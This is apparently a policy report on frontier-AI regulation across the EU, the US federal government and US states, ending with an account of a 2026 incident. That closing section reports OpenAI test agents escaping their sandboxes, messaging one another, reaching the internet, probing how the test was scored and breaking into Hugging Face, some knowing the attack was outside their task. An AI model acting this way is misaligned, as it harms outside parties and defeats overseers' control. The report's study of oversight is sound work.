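| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
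| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delays matter a great deal to job applicants and others whom the high-risk rules protect, but they left the rules on systemic risk unchanged. The new ban carries a heavier penalty than those rules do. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of turnover. The company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for failing to address the risk of losing control of its models.

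### The complaint that the Act burdens Europe and its threshold is out of date

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back. Compliance is indeed a heavier burden for a company trying to catch up, because a market leader can spread the cost of the same legal and testing work over far more revenue.

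The systemic-risk rules, though, create this problem for very few European companies. Only about ten companies worldwide received the Commission's safety questions, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. European firms that build products on another company's model benefit from the Act, because the developer has to tell them what the model can and cannot do. The high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed, affect many more European businesses. Some small firms wanted the Commission to do more. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first break-in by an autonomous AI agent with "silence".

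The criticism of the threshold is harder to answer, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment by the number of fragments in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model rivalled leading American ones on many tests. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

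Few models had crossed the threshold when negotiators agreed on it in late 2023, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Because the threshold is fixed, it will increasingly cover models well behind the frontier.

Defenders can reply that the threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a capable small model, exempt a harmless large one, and change the figure without a new law. This is a good answer if the AI Office has staff who can spot mistakes. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners including The Future Society and Pour Demain noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

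### The complaint that it came late and has too few staff

Enforcement began more than five years after the first draft. The clearest warning so far came only weeks before enforcement began, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting these duties.

The Commission told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave a total of about 125 in October. Even on the higher count, the safety team is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff, and the AI Office has many other rules to enforce. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented 38 extra staff as already on their way, but Soares reports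 that they were only proposed and still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

One answer to the complaint about timing is that companies needed time to prepare, and the duties began a year before the fines. The Commission sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers. On staffing, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants firm enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The safety team has nearly four people for each company that received questions, which is enough to read documents closely. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, and the office can also call on the Scientific Panel and outside evaluators. But testing every new model in depth would take many more people. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's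 negotiations on the Act, thinks staffing falls far short of what the risks require.

More staff would not give the EU access to a model that the American government refuses to let out of the country. Because of American export controls, the Commission waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, which the British institute had tested in April under a voluntary arrangement. The Commission now has a legal right to examine models on the European market. If the American government forbids an export, the Commission can keep the model out of Europe, but that does little to protect Europeans from an agent that escapes in California.

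The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026 under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the EU might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology.

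## The US federal government, from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 accord

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US federal government could bind more of them than any other body. From October 2023 to January 2025 it required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Since then it has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models.

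### What Biden's executive order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot normally create new duties for private companies. Biden therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The order applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold that the EU later adopted, and to smaller models trained mainly on biological data. A company that was training such a model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department:

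- what training it was doing and how it protected the work from theft or sabotage;
- who held the model's weights and how they were secured;
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done about any faults.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. But the order created no licensing requirement and no power to stop a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

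Agencies did much of what Biden asked. By January 2024 the Commerce Department was demanding reports, and NIST set up the AI Safety Institute and published guidance on managing AI risks. The White House said in October 2024 that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks on schedule. The reporting system was less complete. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule to require quarterly reports and another to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but neither was final when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Epoch AI estimates that the first released model to pass the 10^26 threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month.

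### From revocation to voluntary review

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 proposals, many meant to speed up construction and exports. The plan assigned the renamed testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks but did not restore the duty to report.

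The administration then turned to the states, some of which had begun to regulate AI. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so Trump told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override them.

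The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. According to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these aims concerns a model that escapes control. A law that followed this list and also overrode state laws could have removed state safety duties without replacing them with federal ones.

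Trump partly reversed himself in June 2026 by signing an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models before release. Newsday (2026) reported that the government may spend up to a month vetting a model for national security risks and that developers can decline to take part. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) wrote that Trump had rejected a draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

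Trump's order only partly restores Biden's policy, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle. Biden's order compelled companies to hand over information, including their own test results, whereas Trump's asks them to cooperate but lets officials examine the model itself. Outsiders could not judge how well the new system worked, because the administration kept the detailed framework confidential. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish it.

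The government also showed in June that it could stop a model. The Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This was more forceful than anything in Biden's order, but it relied on export-control powers, which Congress did not design for judging whether a model is safe.

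### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

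The text is one page long, and every company made the same promises. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it. Each company will:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must keep models from hacking into systems;
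2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the safeguards;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process, with reports from both sets of checkers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

On paper, the accord requires more of some companies than their own safety frameworks do, since many of those require neither internal auditors nor regular outside review. The accord also covers training, which the EU's AI Act exempts. It therefore applies to an agent that breaks out during a test.

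The auditing is the weak point. Each company's external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms give no government body a right to see the findings. They don't specify what the auditor must examine, how often, or what level of risk is too high. A company could hire a friendly auditor and, if the report was critical anyway, keep it private without breaking its promise. None of the six companies promised to pause if its controls failed.

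The accord is not legally enforceable and sets no consequence for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one. The commission would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses. The signatories wrote that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into law, but they set no date.

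### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its main task, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), is to recommend within 120 days what role the federal government should play. It will also look at how companies report break-ins and other incidents, and at whether the government could respond better with its existing powers. Counting from Trump's announcement, its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

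The group held its first meeting in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. Clayton said afterwards that the group had set out a "protocol and path" for ensuring that companies implement the accord.

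This gives the accord a senior official who asks companies whether they have kept their promises, which it lacked before. However, Clayton has announced no way to verify their answers and no penalty for unsatisfactory ones. The group's purpose, in Trump's words, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so it has to promote the industry as well as watch it.

### Why the administration prefers self-policing

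Trump's main argument is competition with China. When he signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If that is right, a rule that slows American companies could let a rival government get a decisive technology first.

That is a serious objection to a long halt on American development, but a weak one to audits and incident reports, which take little time and which the administration already wants companies to adopt voluntarily. The belief that second place is worthless may also increase the pressure to cut corners that Bostrom's race model describes.

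The administration also distrusts the people who warn about AI. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump replied by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". In 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would favour it over smaller companies.

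Independent scientists give the same warning as the large companies. Those companies do sometimes ask for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, but that motive would not explain the scientists' warning. Stuart Russell, who does not sell a frontier model, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Lawmakers can also address concern about small companies by exempting them, as the leading bills in Congress do.

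Critics of the administration also distrust the executives but draw the opposite conclusion. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Nvidia scandal showed why Huang could not be trusted without regulation. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, self-policing would become less reliable as the danger grew. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge is also an argument for a rule that binds every developer.

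### Why Congress has not passed a law

Congress has passed narrower AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 on non-consensual intimate images. A general law on frontier models has stalled largely over preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which shows that few senators were willing to block state regulation without offering anything in return. It is harder to decide how much state authority to give up for a federal law that does contain safety rules.

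Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such a trade in June 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, ten times the centre's budget, and put it in charge of a system of outside audits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its effect on the states.

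The leadership and calendar of Congress made AI legislation harder to pass. Republicans controlled both chambers and mostly focused on supporting innovation. When the calls for a slowdown came in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had one working week left before it recessed for the elections. Members were also divided among many proposals. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was revising an older safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright. The two House bills below are the most developed attempts to let the government stop a dangerous model.

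### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, but the law firm may have meant the earlier draft. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July.

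| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from hosted AI systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop |
| Main duties | Publish model reports and report incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework and hire auditors | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days |
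| Regulator | Commerce Department, with a new under secretary for AI security | Department of Homeland Security |
| Power to halt a model | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, including during development | After an incident, in proportion to it |
| Maximum fine for defying a halt | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Effect on state law | Bars states from setting their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides only state public-records laws, for information that companies submit |

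The FRONTIER Act imposes more duties on larger companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer must undergo an annual audit once it has spent $1 billion on AI over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. A developer with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also retain a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a much stronger check than the accord's auditor, which is chosen by the company and reports only to its board.

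The standard the verifier applies is looser. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company may therefore take more risk if it can plausibly promise greater benefits. Developers of the most powerful models can promise cures for major diseases, so the test may allow the most risk for the models that Bostrom thought most dangerous.

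The commerce secretary can halt a model, first with a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days and can be issued without warning if the danger is too close. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing and later go to court. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison. These powers cover models still in training or used only by the company's own staff, which matters for loss of control. But the decision belongs to a cabinet member whom the president can fire, and the same section forbids the rest of the government from using any other route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An administration that did not believe in the danger could leave the power unused.

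The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The government can order them to take these steps once it decides that an incident has occurred. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a model hiding what it is doing from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended, so officials would not always have to wait for deaths before acting.

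They would still have to wait for something to go wrong, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". Companies could argue that this exempts break-ins like those in the summer, which began in tests, though the government could answer that an agent on someone else's network is no longer in a test. A more serious problem is that the bill counts sabotage of a shutdown as an incident, but its remedy is an order to shut the model down. That may work if the company can still cut the power to its own machines, but it does nothing about copies of the model running elsewhere.

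### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the results at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with three seats still unsettled. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But the question combined the two issues, and many voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

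The new Democratic majorities take over in January 2027. They are large enough to pass a bill in the House but not to make it law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would require two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

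A veto is not certain. Trump signed an accord that leaves room for legislation, and the FRONTIER Act has Republican sponsors. He also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which gives Democrats something to offer him. But Trahan is moving away from that deal. Lau and colleagues describe a new version of her bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

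The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. LegiScan's record from September shows no action after its referral to committee, and CityNews reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no consensus on preemption or on what a final law should include. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI safety bills, but some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Purser was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, partly because several states had passed their own laws and put pressure on Congress to act.

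## US state laws on frontier AI

While Congress argued about preemption, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two start to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits, a requirement that California's legislature approved in 2024 but its governor vetoed.

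### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed protection against cyber-attack, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training a model. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have written the auditing standards.

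A developer whose model caused a death, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat. The state attorney general could also have asked a court to order the company to stop.

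Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk backed the bill. Anthropic said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI was among the opponents, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened.

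Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

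Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe the first reason. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. The law Newsom signed a year later supports this argument, since it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. It therefore does not cover capable smaller models such as DeepSeek's V3, which took about a thirtieth of that computing power to train.

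### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

SB 53 kept the computing threshold, the idea of a written safety plan and whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the state board. Early versions of SB 53 still included independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million, but legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the final bill, while business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce still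 wanted changes.

### How the law works

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models above the threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight;
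- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

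The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, but the law gives the state no power to stop a release. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers.

A company may not punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but this protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises late amendments that narrowed the group. Outside contractors who test a company's models are not covered, though they may be the first to find a fault. Other employees can still rely on an older California law when they report that their employer has broken the law, though it helps them less when they have found a danger but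 no violation.

### When a company keeps to a vague framework

Suppose a company's framework promises to test for dangerous abilities "where appropriate" and says the company "may consider" delaying a release if the risk is "severe". Its testers find that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The managers discuss a delay, decide the risk is not severe and release the model. The company has followed its framework, so the attorney general would struggle to fine it for breaking it.

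The attorney general could argue instead that the framework itself doesn't meet the statute's requirements. A framework that skipped one of the ten subjects clearly wouldn't meet them, and failing to publish a compliant framework carries the same maximum fine. It is less certain whether a company can comply by covering every subject in empty phrases. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, and Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

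The company would also have to summarise the testers' results in its report on the model. If it claimed they had found nothing, it could be fined for a false statement, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can. Customers, journalists and legislators might therefore learn enough to object, although the release would still be legal.

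Now suppose a more careful competitor promises not to release a model until outside experts have spent 50 hours trying, and failing, to make it help with a weapon. The company stops the experts after 40 hours and releases the model. It has broken its framework and can be fined, even though it took far more care than the first company. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises. A company can also weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not forbid a change like Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026.

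### Incident reports and enforcement so far

The best-known test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

This is because the definition counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

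This was partly a choice, because legislators had narrowed some categories in an earlier draft to incidents that cause harm. As a result, officials are not guaranteed to hear about a loss of control until somebody is hurt. The state most needs to know about escapes that cause no harm, because the next one may cause some.

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This doesn't show that companies have complied, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized summaries of these reports in 2027, which may at least show whether anyone has been reporting incidents.

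On 18 September, Newsom responded to the break-ins by ordering state agencies to recommend stronger rules. He asked how the state could require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and reports of a wider range of incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He had vetoed some of these measures in SB 1047. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, including safety and security standards and ways to respond to an emergency (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

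### New York, Illinois and California's auditing laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies as broadly bipartisan.

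In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California AI bills. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which check AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | State bodies | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | 1 January 2026 |
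| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of similar size | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of similar size | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year | Emergency management agency and attorney general receive reports | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
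| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Organisations that verify or audit AI systems | Meet state standards | Government Operations Agency | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both say that the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) says 2027, but it came out before the governor signed the bill.

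### What an audit adds to disclosure

When a law requires only disclosure, the state learns that a company has broken its promise if the company admits it or a whistleblower reports it. An auditor with access to the company's records might discover that the 50 hours of testing in the earlier example had lasted only 40. Illinois will require companies to publish a redacted audit report and send copies to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. This makes its audits stronger than those in the White House accord, which go to a committee of the company's own board.

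But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois audits assess compliance. An auditor examining the company with the vague framework might confirm that its managers had considered a delay. The company would then pass its audit even though it had released a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The company also hires the auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client.

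California's new laws could improve the supply of competent auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. An earlier version of SB 813 went further, proposing a state commission to write both minimum requirements and a more demanding set of safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the final scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

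The audits will also start late. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, before that summer's break-ins, but Illinois will not require them until January 2028.

### The federal gap and the patchwork

Supporters argue that the states acted because Washington would not. Newsom made this argument when he signed SB 53, and McNerney repeated it in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, adds that state laws can produce evidence for better federal ones. It argues that governments should first make companies reveal what they know, because regulating too early may fix the wrong rules in place and waiting may leave governments unprepared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the group whose advice shaped SB 53, so the report is partly a defence of his own work. It accepts, however, that California needs stronger evaluation, better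 information on serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement.

The evidence argument has merit, but it depends on companies being required to report the events that matter. SB 53's reporting rules played no part in how the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in in 2026.

The three state laws are similar enough that a company can usually satisfy all of them by writing one framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes them as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. For now, that description fits better than "emerging patchwork", the term used by Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden. Opponents say that a different law in each state creates needless work, but any company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford the extra paperwork. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency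 Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, and it bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

The burden could grow if several more states wrote their own audit standards, because a developer might have to pay for much the same audit many times. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026, and that states may move faster than Congress. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. A single federal law could solve this problem if it still required audits.

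### Whether the fines are large enough

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 gives no grace period, though it ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for the companies the law covers. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion earns it in 26 minutes. The EU could fine the larger company around 600 times as much. The attorney general may be able to seek penalties for several violations, but even 20 of them would cost that company less than a day's revenue.

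Anthropic's letter gives a better defence of SB 53, arguing that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that already publishes its results loses little by being required to continue, and gains some assurance that its competitors must publish theirs. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may also matter more to a company than the fine. These pressures can keep companies publishing, but a higher fine would not make them safer unless the law also set a limit on acceptable risk.

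## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what institutions did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, to attack another company. OpenAI stopped them once it noticed, and the damage was limited, so this was a much smaller event than the one Bostrom feared. It is still the best evidence so far of how well company promises, testing institutes and laws work when something goes wrong.

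### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from each other and the internet. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release caused most of the trouble.

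The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

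The non-profit METR (formerly ARC Evals) found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how it was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked another company for no gain in their scores. They kept going because they were not sure they had succeeded, like the AI that runs the paperclip factory in Bostrom's example.

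The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
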